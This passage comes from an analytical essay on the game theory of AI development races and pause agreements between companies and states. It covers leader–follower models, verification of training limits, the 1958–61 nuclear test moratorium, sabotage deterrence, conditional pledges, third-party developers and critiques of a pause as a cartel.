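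The benchmark leaves out strategies that change during the race. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk of a setback, a player who chose Unsafe once against an always-safe rival would win the whole prize with a 10% risk, and could expect about 99 points instead of 59. When Fernández Domingos and Han added strategies that copy the rival's last move, always playing Safe was not an equilibrium in any group. In the 90% group, the only equilibrium was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. Against an always-unsafe rival, a player who does this stays half a step behind and loses the race, but never risks a setback.

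The strongest predictor of a player's choice was the rival's choice in the previous round. If the rival had chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis ignored players' first-round choices (p = 0.11). If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with a larger lead raising the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

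Both results also came from exploratory analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered predictions about the level of risk and players' appetite for it, and the data supported neither. The effects of the rival's last choice and of race position both narrowly missed statistical significance in the regression they had planned in advance, which allows for differences between pairs.

Unlike in an AI race, a setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it, so a follower could let the leader win without fearing the leader's accident. The experiment also gave every participant a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition.

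### Spending a lead on safety

A follower has more reason to let the leader win if the leader will use its advantage to be careful. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model and study when the leader will be careful.

If luck plays no part and two states know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.9 and a lead of 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the follower chooses 0.05. The leader's extra precautions use up its entire lead. If the lead doubled to 0.9, the leader would choose complete safety.

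Luck matters less in a race with more of what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. A state whose score (capability minus safety) is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65% of the time at a decisiveness of 6 and about 88% of the time at 20. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because cutting safety is more likely to change who wins.

Luck also affects whether it helps for rivals to know each other's capabilities. States compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover that they are close. In the main example, where enmity is high, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than each state knowing only its own if decisiveness is above about 6, and safer if it is below that.

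A leader that doesn't know it is ahead may behave like a follower. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by quickly building intercontinental missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. They contrast this with the launch of Sputnik, which revealed a close rival's real progress and led President Eisenhower to speed up a delayed American satellite project. They chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence for it.

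A lead is worth less if the follower's AI can also cause a disaster. Suppose the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability. Unless complete safety was already the best choice, each state then chooses a safety level 45% lower than if only the winner's precautions mattered. Each has less reason to be careful because some of the benefit would go to its rival.

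### When catching up makes a race safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that a race can become safer when the follower catches up, even though the danger of a close race seems to be a reason to keep the follower behind.

In their model, two states gradually learn to build a powerful technology. At any time, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy the technology without risking a disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and defeat lowers the losing state's payoff by e, which is always less than 1.

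A simplified version of the follower's choice shows why its position matters. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a chance w of winning and a chance d of causing a disaster, and otherwise loses anyway. Winning saves it e, while a disaster costs it an extra 1 − e, so it should gamble if

we > d(1 − e).

If gambling carries a 10% chance of disaster (d) and a 20% chance of winning (w), the follower gambles when defeat is more than a third as bad as a disaster. If w is only 2%, the follower gambles only when defeat is more than five-sixths as bad.

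The most dangerous follower is one that hates to lose and has a reasonable chance of winning with what it already has. The leader may also take more risks against such a follower, to finish before the follower causes a disaster. If this follower caught up, it could deploy something just as powerful that it understood better, and the risk would fall. If the follower minds losing less or is less capable, catching up raises the risk, because it would have waited while it was behind but starts to deploy once it is level.

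These results differ from those of Emery-Xu and colleagues partly because states in this model can wait until they know more. A follower that catches up also learns how to deploy a given technology more safely. The effect of a pause may depend on what the follower gains during it. Better safety knowledge could make the follower more cautious, whereas more chips might help it catch up without making it more cautious.

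Partial progress on safety can also increase the risk of disaster. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the follower waits while it is behind, and above 20% the leader waits too. Reducing that chance from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Reducing enmity never increases the risk in their model, so it is a better aim than managing the gap between rivals, which Stafford and colleagues don't recommend to other countries as a general policy.

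### Pausing from behind

A follower with almost no chance of winning may do better by stopping than by gambling. The forum post *Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically* argues that such a follower should pause and make sure the leader knows it. The follower will lose in any case, but a leader that no longer has to hurry might take more care. The post sets four conditions for the follower:

- It can't catch up if both sides continue at their current speeds.
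- The leader won't slow down enough out of caution to let it overtake.
- It would rather survive and lose to the leader than have AI take over.
- Whoever first reaches a critical level of capability will control the world, so the follower gains nothing by finishing second.

The leader should then pause too, provided it would know if the follower resumed, could stay ahead by resuming as well, and expects no breakthrough that would let the follower overtake it.

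The post claims that if these conditions hold, the follower has reason to stop even if it thinks the danger is small and the leader probably won't pause, because any chance of a safer outcome is a gain. But this is true only if the follower has no chance of winning, and the post acknowledges that in reality its conditions may hold only with some probability.

Suppose that the race has a 15% chance of disaster and that the leader could reduce this to 5% if the follower stopped. Let u be the follower's chance of finishing first if it continues, b the chance that the leader uses the extra time for safety, and v the value to the follower of a safe win by the leader. The follower's own safe win is worth 1 and a disaster −2. It should pause if

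0.1b(v + 2) > 0.85u(1 − v).

| Value of the leader's safe win (v) | Chance that the leader uses the time for safety (b) | The follower should pause if its chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 3% |
| −1.8 | 50% | 0.4% |

In the last row, the follower considers defeat almost as bad as a disaster, so it should continue even with a 1% chance of winning. A follower has reason to pause only if it values the leader's safe win well above a disaster and believes that the leader will use the extra time to make its AI safer.

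The post's conditions also work against each other. If the winner will control the world, defeat is at its worst, so the follower is less likely to clearly prefer defeat to a disaster. But if second place is worth something, as it has been for AI companies, the follower has a reason to keep racing.

Some theoretical work suggests that a leader would use the time well. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model without luck, the leader uses a larger lead for safety, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a leader may wait at the safety threshold until its rival catches up. But the post acknowledges that with more than two competitors, everyone except the leader would have to pause.

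In May 2026, the post's author disowned most of the argument, saying that AI progress might not be smooth enough for it to work and that a short pause didn't seem nearly long enough to solve alignment.

### Who gains from freezing positions?

Developers negotiating a joint pause also have to settle what happens to the leader's advantage. Freezing positions favours the leader, while letting the follower catch up gives the leader less reason to agree. The example at the start of this section shows how much room there is for compromise when either developer could win by breaking the pause.

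| Leader's chance of winning after the pause | Leader keeps the pause if C is above | Follower keeps the pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (positions frozen) | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| 65% | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 50% (follower catches up) | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Anything that makes one side more willing to keep the pause makes the other less willing by the same amount. If both sides put C at 4, the pause can hold only if it leaves the leader with between 37.5% and 62.5%. A leader that starts at 80% would have to give up at least 17.5 percentage points. Its expected payoff would still be 0.70, compared with 0.11 in a joint race.

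In this example, the two sides can agree on a division only if their values of C add up to at least 6. A leader that puts C at 1 needs at least a 75% chance of winning, and the follower will accept that only if it puts C at 5 or more. A leader that isn't very worried about disaster can therefore make a deal only with a follower that is very worried.

The leader could instead keep its position and offer the follower something else. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons receive help with peaceful nuclear technology. But Stafford and Trager find that when technological leadership is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only for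 some sizes of the gap between leader and follower.

Even if both sides agree on a division, it may not last. If computing power keeps growing during a pause, as Gan assumes, a pause that limits training but not chips would gradually erode the leader's advantage. Each side would also want to improve its position before the pause began, which could make matters worse.

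## What would make an agreement to pause enforceable?

An agreement to pause can deter cheating if the other parties would probably detect a breach and respond before the cheater gained a decisive lead. In the earlier repeated game, where a permanent win was worth 1 per period, the pause held as long as a cheater had less than a 48% chance of winning before its rival responded. If a win was worth 5 per period, the limit fell to 8%.

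Suppose a response takes three months to work, and inspectors have the same chance of finding a breach each month. The table shows how high that chance must be to keep the cheater within those limits.

| Time a cheat needs for a decisive lead | Monthly chance of detection needed if a win is worth 1 | Monthly chance needed if a win is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 52% | 92% |
| 6 months | 22% | 57% |
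| 12 months | 8% | 25% |
| 24 months | 3% | 11% |

Even mediocre inspectors can protect the pause if cheating takes a year. If it takes only four months, they have to find the breach in the first month, because the response takes another three. A faster response can help as much as better inspection, since cutting the response time from three months to one would reduce the 52% in the first row to 22%. An agreement can also slow cheating by limiting the chips that anyone could use in secret.

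### What inspectors can see

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base a draft treaty on this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

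Governments would look for existing chips through supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence work and inspections. They could track new chips from the factory, since only a few companies make them. Inspectors would check whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues expect these checks to require physical access at first. Later, the chips might report their own use directly to an international agency, as *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes.

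These limits affect how quickly someone could cheat. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 useful operations a second, so 16 of them would take about two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. A hidden data centre with 10,000 H100s would pass that limit in little more than a day, and could complete a training run 100 times as large in less than four months. But its owner would have to hide the purchase of more than $300 million of chips and an electricity supply of more than 10 megawatts.

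An agreement could rely on embedded evaluators to find out what unreleased models can do, since monitoring chips doesn't reveal this. These outside assessors would have employee-like access to a developer's unreleased models and internal work, and could notice a breach months before the developer released anything. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to enforce limits on research, including full-time auditors inside AI companies. The precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Evaluators also have to know that the developer hasn't substituted a weaker model for the real one, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the authenticity of evaluations as a separate problem from finding chips and checking what they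 are doing.

Employees may report breaches that inspectors miss. Scher suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Large projects are more likely to be reported than small ones. If each member of staff independently had a 1% chance of reporting a breach in a given year, a project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure that year, but one with ten people would have only a 10% chance. A government running a secret project could also make reporting less likely by choosing loyal staff and threatening them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers how to protect whistleblowers from their own state, and Scher suggests offering asylum to them and their families.

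### What inspectors could miss

Better algorithms are much harder to detect than large training runs. Scher cites an analysis that found about half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. Under MIRI's treaty, anyone could legally keep twice that many without monitoring.

Such discoveries shorten the time a cheat needs. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power required to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in just over four years, and nobody would need approval to train it. A single breakthrough can also reduce the requirement sharply without much warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it about sevenfold, as much as nearly two years of ordinary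 progress would.

A limit on training runs alone would therefore get weaker every year. The agency in *Keep the Future Human* could respond by lowering the limit. MIRI's treaty goes further and bans research that would advance frontier AI or make the treaty harder to verify. This might include work on training one model across many scattered sites.

Scher gives some reasons to think a research ban could work. Ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to test them properly. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would reduce total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the hundredfold reduction in computing power would take about 40 years instead of four.

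This is probably optimistic, because the people who carried on would be the most determined, and AI systems may soon do much of the research. Copies of these systems are harder to find than people, especially if they can run on ordinary computers. But governments could monitor AI systems more closely than people without raising the same legal objections.

### Why states may refuse inspection

More intrusive inspection would detect breaches sooner, but it may expose more than a state will accept. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. In the paper's model, monitoring must reveal enough to deter a state from arming in secret, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces.

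The faster a state could succeed by cheating, the more reliable monitoring has to be. Suppose success in a secret weapons programme would be worth five times as much to a state as keeping the agreement, both measured against what it would get if the agreement collapsed. If the programme has a 5% chance of succeeding in any month, monitors need at least a 21% chance of detecting it in each month that it hasn't yet succeeded to deter the state, ignoring what the programme costs. If the monthly chance of success is 10%, they need a 44% chance of detection, and if it is 20%, they need 100%.

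If inspection carried no security risk, a state could always allow enough of it to make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as an example of severe risk. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for concealing the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have helped it remove him.

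In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to reduce the risk of inspections exposing military secrets in their treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that their own country couldn't accept them. They later proposed monitoring a single missile factory with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the details of other missiles.

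An inspector in an AI data centre might learn how a company's best models work, what the armed forces use them for, or how to disable the site. Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests this risk is smaller when private companies run the data centres in an open society, and would grow if a government moved the work to secret military sites. AI developers might use something like the missile sensor. Scher describes AI systems that would read a developer's code and report to inspectors only whether it broke the rules. Inspectors would still have to be sure that the system was given all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

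### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused nuclear tests between 1958 and 1961 without a treaty binding them to do so. In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when negotiations on a permanent ban would begin, if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that all three countries hurried to carry out more tests before that date. The United States and Britain later extended their promises to the end of 1959. According to TIME, the Soviet Union said it would not resume testing until another country did.

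Tests in the atmosphere were easy to detect, but underground tests were harder. Experts from both sides thought that about 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions of at least 5 kilotons (the force of 5,000 tons of TNT). Their only data came from one underground test. After a few more tests, an American seismologist estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like 5-kiloton explosions. The true number was about zero, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). Another American calculated that a cheat could make an explosion's signal up to 300 times weaker by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

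The two sides disagreed about how many suspicious events inspectors should be able to visit. The United States first wanted about 20 inspections a year, and Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", the kind of fear Coe and Vaynman describe. Some American officials were prepared to accept imperfect monitoring because it would still discourage cheating, but conservative senators demanded a system that nobody could evade.

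Nobody needed seismology to detect the end of the moratorium, because Khrushchev announced it. In August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin and under pressure from his military, he said the Soviet Union would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. The United States resumed underground tests about two weeks later but didn't test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union resumed. By then the Soviet Union had carried out dozens of tests, including the largest explosion in history, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. An American scientific panel found that the Soviet Union was catching up.

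The United States detected the Soviet tests immediately but was slow to respond in full. Kennedy concluded that a future ban would need inspections for test preparations as well as for tests, according to TIME's *The Atom Decision to Test*. An AI developer that kept its staff and chips ready during a pause could gain a similar head start by openly leaving the agreement. That head start might be decisive, whereas the Soviet one wasn't because both sides already had enough weapons to deter an attack.

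The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited only the tests that countries could monitor without inspectors: those in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 nuclear tests underground. A treaty that limited only large AI training runs might similarly push developers towards better algorithms.

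Verification also improved faster than the negotiators expected. Richards and Zavales report that by the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. The American government had raised its annual spending on seismology from about $0.7 million to many times that. Governments that can't yet verify a broad AI pause could therefore start with a narrow one and pay for the research that would let them extend it.

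### How could the other parties respond?

The most obvious response to cheating is to resume the race. A cheat's head start is the time its rivals take to notice plus the time they need to restart, and they can restart sooner if they have kept their chips and researchers together. But if every party keeps its chips, a cheat can also move faster. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their proposed treaty, which leaves existing data centres in place so that people can keep using today's AI. If countries dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Its rivals couldn't resume any faster, but they would have years to stop it by other means.

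Sanctions and chip controls work more slowly. A country that already has enough chips for a decisive training run could finish it before export controls had much effect. Sanctions might still deter that country by making winning less profitable, unless it expected to win so decisively that nobody could enforce them.

Chip controls are also a better threat against some countries than others. Of the four leading chip manufacturers that Scher names, only SMIC is Chinese, while TSMC, Intel and Samsung are based in the United States or places friendly to it. The United States can therefore threaten China with a loss of chips much more easily than China can threaten the United States.

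Export controls are more useful against countries that stay outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. That would give the coalition more time to restrict that developer's supply of chips or persuade its government to join.

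### Would sabotage deter a breach?

Sabotage could work faster, because rivals would slow the cheat directly instead of having to catch up. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence based on sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals might secretly interfere with its training runs and, if necessary, damage its data centres. Expecting this, no state would try. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers dares to attack because the other could retaliate.

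Root's RAND paper of June 2026 is less reassuring. In his one-shot game between the United States and China, their economies would grow most if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. The game becomes less stable if AI breakthroughs can produce "wonder weapons" or if either side can strike first. Root finds that repeating the game also makes matters worse, although repetition made cooperation possible in the simpler games above.

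The threat of sabotage can deter a state from racing only if racing makes sabotage more likely. Suppose a state would gain 0.1 by breaking a joint pause, as in the earlier example, and lose 1 if it were sabotaged. The threat works if breaking the pause raises the chance of sabotage by more than ten percentage points. If the state's rivals would sabotage it whether or not it paused, as in Root's equilibrium, the threat gives it no reason to pause.

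In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also published by RAND, Mazarr doubts that MAIM's threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, leaving no clear point at which to attack. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. A state might also race in the hope of finishing before anyone could stop it.

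Worst of all, in Mazarr's view, each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, ready to attack at any sign of a breakthrough. He points out that Cold War deterrence rested on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, while MAIM depends on a constant threat to strike first.

These objections seem stronger against bombing data centres than against interfering with a training run. Even a few months' delay could give the other parties time to respond in other ways. An agreed definition of a breach, such as MIRI's limit on training runs, would also provide the clear threshold that Mazarr thinks is missing.

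But the threat of sabotage could make a pause harder to verify. An attacker could use a list of data centres meant for inspectors to choose targets, so a state that fears sabotage has more reason to keep inspectors out. Mazarr's alternative is for the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and for the United States to hide, disperse and protect its own. These measures would make an attack less tempting, but hiding and dispersing projects would also make them harder to inspect. Mazarr isn't trying to enforce a pause, however, and recommends that the United States keep investing in AI.

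### Pledges, laws and shared benefits

An agreement can also change how much the parties gain by cheating. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate. For each factor, the table lists the payoff it changes in the two-player game and an example of a policy that might help.

| Factor | Effect in the game | Example |
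|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each player thinks the other is more likely to pause | Regular inspections |
| Shared upside | R rises | Shared benefits during a pause |
| Low exposure | S rises | Help for a developer that pauses alone |
| Low advantage | T falls | Penalties for breaking the pause |
| Shared downside | P falls | Evidence that a joint race is dangerous |

In a stag hunt, any of these makes pausing a better choice. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, only a higher R or a lower T can make a joint pause an equilibrium.

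A pledge that binds only if rivals join lets a developer commit itself without the risk of pausing alone. Suppose the payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, and each player can sign a pledge to pause if the other signs too. Unless both sign, both are free to race. If the pledge is binding, the payoffs are:

| | B signs | B does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| A signs | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| A does not sign | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

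A can't lose by signing. If B signs, A gets 3 instead of 2, and if B doesn't, A gets 2 either way. The same is true of B, so both have reason to sign, even if they don't trust each other. It is also an equilibrium for neither to sign, but a fragile one, because either player could sign without ending up worse off.

If nobody enforces the pledge, the players still face the original prisoner's dilemma after they sign, so both race and get 2. Every cell of the table becomes 2, 2, so signing achieves nothing. Eisenhower's 1958 offer was an unenforced conditional pledge. It lasted as long as it did partly because each government could expect the other to answer a new test with tests of its own.

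A penalty can make the pledge binding if detection is likely enough. A player gains 1 point by racing against a paused rival, so the penalty has to exceed 2 points if the chance of detection is 50%, and 10 points if it is 10%. The penalty also has to arrive before the cheater is powerful enough to ignore it.

With more than two developers, a pledge needs a rule about how many must join before it takes effect. If five developers are each 90% likely to sign, independently, a pledge that requires all five has a 59% chance of taking effect. One that requires at least four has a 92% chance. But under the four-developer rule, each developer might hope to be the one that stays out while the others pause, as in a game of chicken.

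When a national law binds every developer in a country, none of them can stay out, and the state can inspect them and punish breaches. A government could also pass a law that takes effect only when rival countries have passed similar ones. Each government would then have to verify that the others were enforcing their laws, including against their own military projects.

Sharing benefits can reduce the temptation to cheat even if there is no penalty for cheating. In the earlier example from Abraham and colleagues' model, halving the gap between winning and losing turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The winner could halve that gap by giving the loser a quarter of the original gap.

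But a country with a decisive lead might refuse to share the prize, so benefits members receive during the pause are more reliable than a promise of a share later. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The coalition could withdraw that access as soon as it discovered a breach, without waiting for sanctions to take effect or for its own developers to catch up.

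## Do the models describe the real players?

Most of the models so far have two players. Each player acts like a single person, knows what every outcome is worth to it, and loses nothing by pausing except its place in the race. None of this is quite true of AI companies or of the United States and China. More realistic assumptions make a pause harder in some ways and easier in others.

### A third developer

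An agreement between two leaders does not by itself stop a third developer. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a laboratory backed by the United Arab Emirates, said its model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. The writer and activist Cory Doctorow puts the gap for Chinese open-weight models at four months in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026). Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so nobody can withdraw it later.

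The more a follower's speed depends on the leaders' work, the longer the leaders can pause before it catches up. A follower that trains its model on a leader's outputs has less to copy once the leader stops. The table gives the follower's speed as a share of the leaders' speed before they slowed down.

| Gap at the start | Follower's speed | Follower draws level if the leaders pause | Follower draws level if they pace at half speed |
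|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 100% | After 4 months | After 8 months |
| 4 months | 75% | After about 5 months | After 16 months |
| 6 months | 100% | After 6 months | After 12 months |
| 6 months | 75% | After 8 months | After 24 months |
| 6 months | 50% | After 12 months | Never |

Pacing protects the leaders' position for longer, although it also gives the follower new models to copy.

If the leaders can resume before the follower overtakes them, the follower's progress limits how long they can pause. If they can't, the follower may prevent the pause altogether. In the earlier worked example with a disaster cost of 4, two equal developers were in a stag hunt. When one paused, the other got 0.60 from pausing too and 0.50 from racing. A third developer that can win only if both leaders stay paused would change these payoffs by racing. A paused leader would then get −0.22, while a leader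 that resumed would be sure to finish first and would get 0.25. The leaders' pause therefore holds only if each thinks the chance that the third developer will race is below about 18%. With a disaster cost of 8, the limit rises to 65%.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal took this problem into account. Fudan University in Shanghai interprets it to mean that a pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop together, with effective verification.

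Few newcomers would have the resources to spoil such an agreement. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told NPR that a few laboratories already have the most computing power, capital and distribution. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, expects even established rivals to struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Chip controls could also keep a newcomer out, unless the newcomer found a way to train a strong model with far fewer chips.

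### Companies and governments are not single players

People inside an AI company often disagree about the risk. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz) quotes a comment by Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July petition, that put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%. According to *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer".

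Investors may not want a slowdown. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars when their leaders called for one, and that AI stocks fell that week. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves the way scientific rivals may, and contrasts the AI industry with the geneticists who agreed on precautions at the Asilomar conference in 1975.

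In the worked example, a company breaks a joint pause if it puts the cost of disaster below 3. Suppose its investors put that cost at 2 and its staff put it at 8. The company would break the pause if the investors alone decided, but if it acted on a weighted average of the two views, giving the staff's view a weight of one sixth would be enough to keep it in.

Staff can also change the payoffs by leaving. At a disaster cost of 2, racing against a paused rival is worth only 0.1 more than pausing too. If breaking a pause drove away enough researchers to reduce the value of racing by more than 0.1, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt.

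The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving goes further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. "We are not in a Prisoners Dilemma", he wrote, arguing that the danger was already great enough to justify anyone at a leading laboratory stopping capabilities research, even if others continued. Each person or company that stopped would also make it easier for others to do the same. Mowshowitz didn't agree that things had reached that point, but said he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

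Governments are divided too. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, while Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the head of the CIA as comparing AI models to nuclear weapons. That comparison could justify either racing or restraint, so it is hard to tell from any one official's statements what "the United States" wants.

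An agency might also break an agreement without its leaders' approval. Suppose the United States and China each have five agencies that could run a secret AI project, and each agency has a 3% chance of starting one against orders in a given year. The chance of at least one breach a year is then 26%, even if both leaders are sincere. Under the grim trigger, any breach that came to light would end the pause for good. The pause would survive more often if each government had time to close down an unauthorised project before the other resumed development. But a government could order a project itself and blame a rogue agency, so this grace period would have to be short.

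### Does talk of a race create one?

In the basic models, payoffs and beliefs are fixed before play begins. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it can make cooperation harder and encourage rivals to cut corners. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh disputed the claim that the United States and China are racing each other to superintelligence.

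A small model shows how the talk could be self-fulfilling. Take the payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, and suppose the United States moves first. It thinks there is a probability h that China will race regardless, and that otherwise China will copy its choice. If the United States races, China races too and the United States gets 2. If the United States pauses, it gets 1 when China races anyway and 3 when China copies it. Pausing is therefore better if h is below 50%.

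If alarming speeches raise h from 40% to 60%, the United States will race. China will then race whichever type it is, and many Americans will take this as proof that the speeches were right. The United States could have learned whether China would pause only by pausing itself.

Mateusz traces how this belief spread in Washington. In 2020, a House committee recommended that the United States focus on winning the AI race. In 2023, Altman warned the Senate that regulation might let "China or somebody else" progress faster. A congressional commission on China later called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, but the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commission cited no evidence for its claims about the Chinese government's intentions.

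The evidence Mateusz gathered suggested that the Chinese Communist Party was mostly interested in specific applications of AI. It wanted China to lead in the technology and to use it for economic, political and military power, a less ambitious goal than dominating the world. But this evidence runs only to early 2025, and a government secretly pursuing superintelligence would not announce it. The strength of Chinese models shows that Chinese companies can follow the leaders closely, but it doesn't show what the Party wants. If anything, publishing a model's weights is an odd way to seek a decisive advantage, since rivals can use them too.

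China has more public evidence about American intentions. Alberto quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei's September essay proposed a slowdown but, according to Tom's Hardware, also called for widening the American lead over China. The state newspaper *China Daily* replied that a global framework excluding China "is not quite global". China may want to join an agreement, or it may only want to discredit one written by its rivals. Either way, an offer to slow down is less believable when it comes with a plan to hold China back.

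If China's leaders mainly want applications, they have less to gain from being first to superintelligence, so T is lower for them and a pause is easier to sustain. A pause would still not be guaranteed, because a country that tries to lead in every application may build much the same systems as one that aims at superintelligence.

### Could a pause be a cartel?

The models usually assume that a developer loses something by pausing and gains only safety. Doctorow thinks a pause would make the companies money. He says that customers can switch AI models at almost no cost, and that OpenAI's best customers did so almost overnight when Anthropic released a major update. Each company must therefore keep paying for each new model before recovering the cost of the previous one.

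A pact to stop competing would free the companies from this. But it would break antitrust law, and customers could turn to Chinese open-weight models. Doctorow argues that fear of superintelligence would give the government a reason to exempt the companies from the law and ban the Chinese models.

Critics on the right make a similar case. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as a way to raise rivals' costs, in which Anthropic accepts outside evaluators voluntarily and then asks governments to impose them on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that only rich, established companies could afford to comply. It also alleges that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has links to Anthropic through one of its funders.

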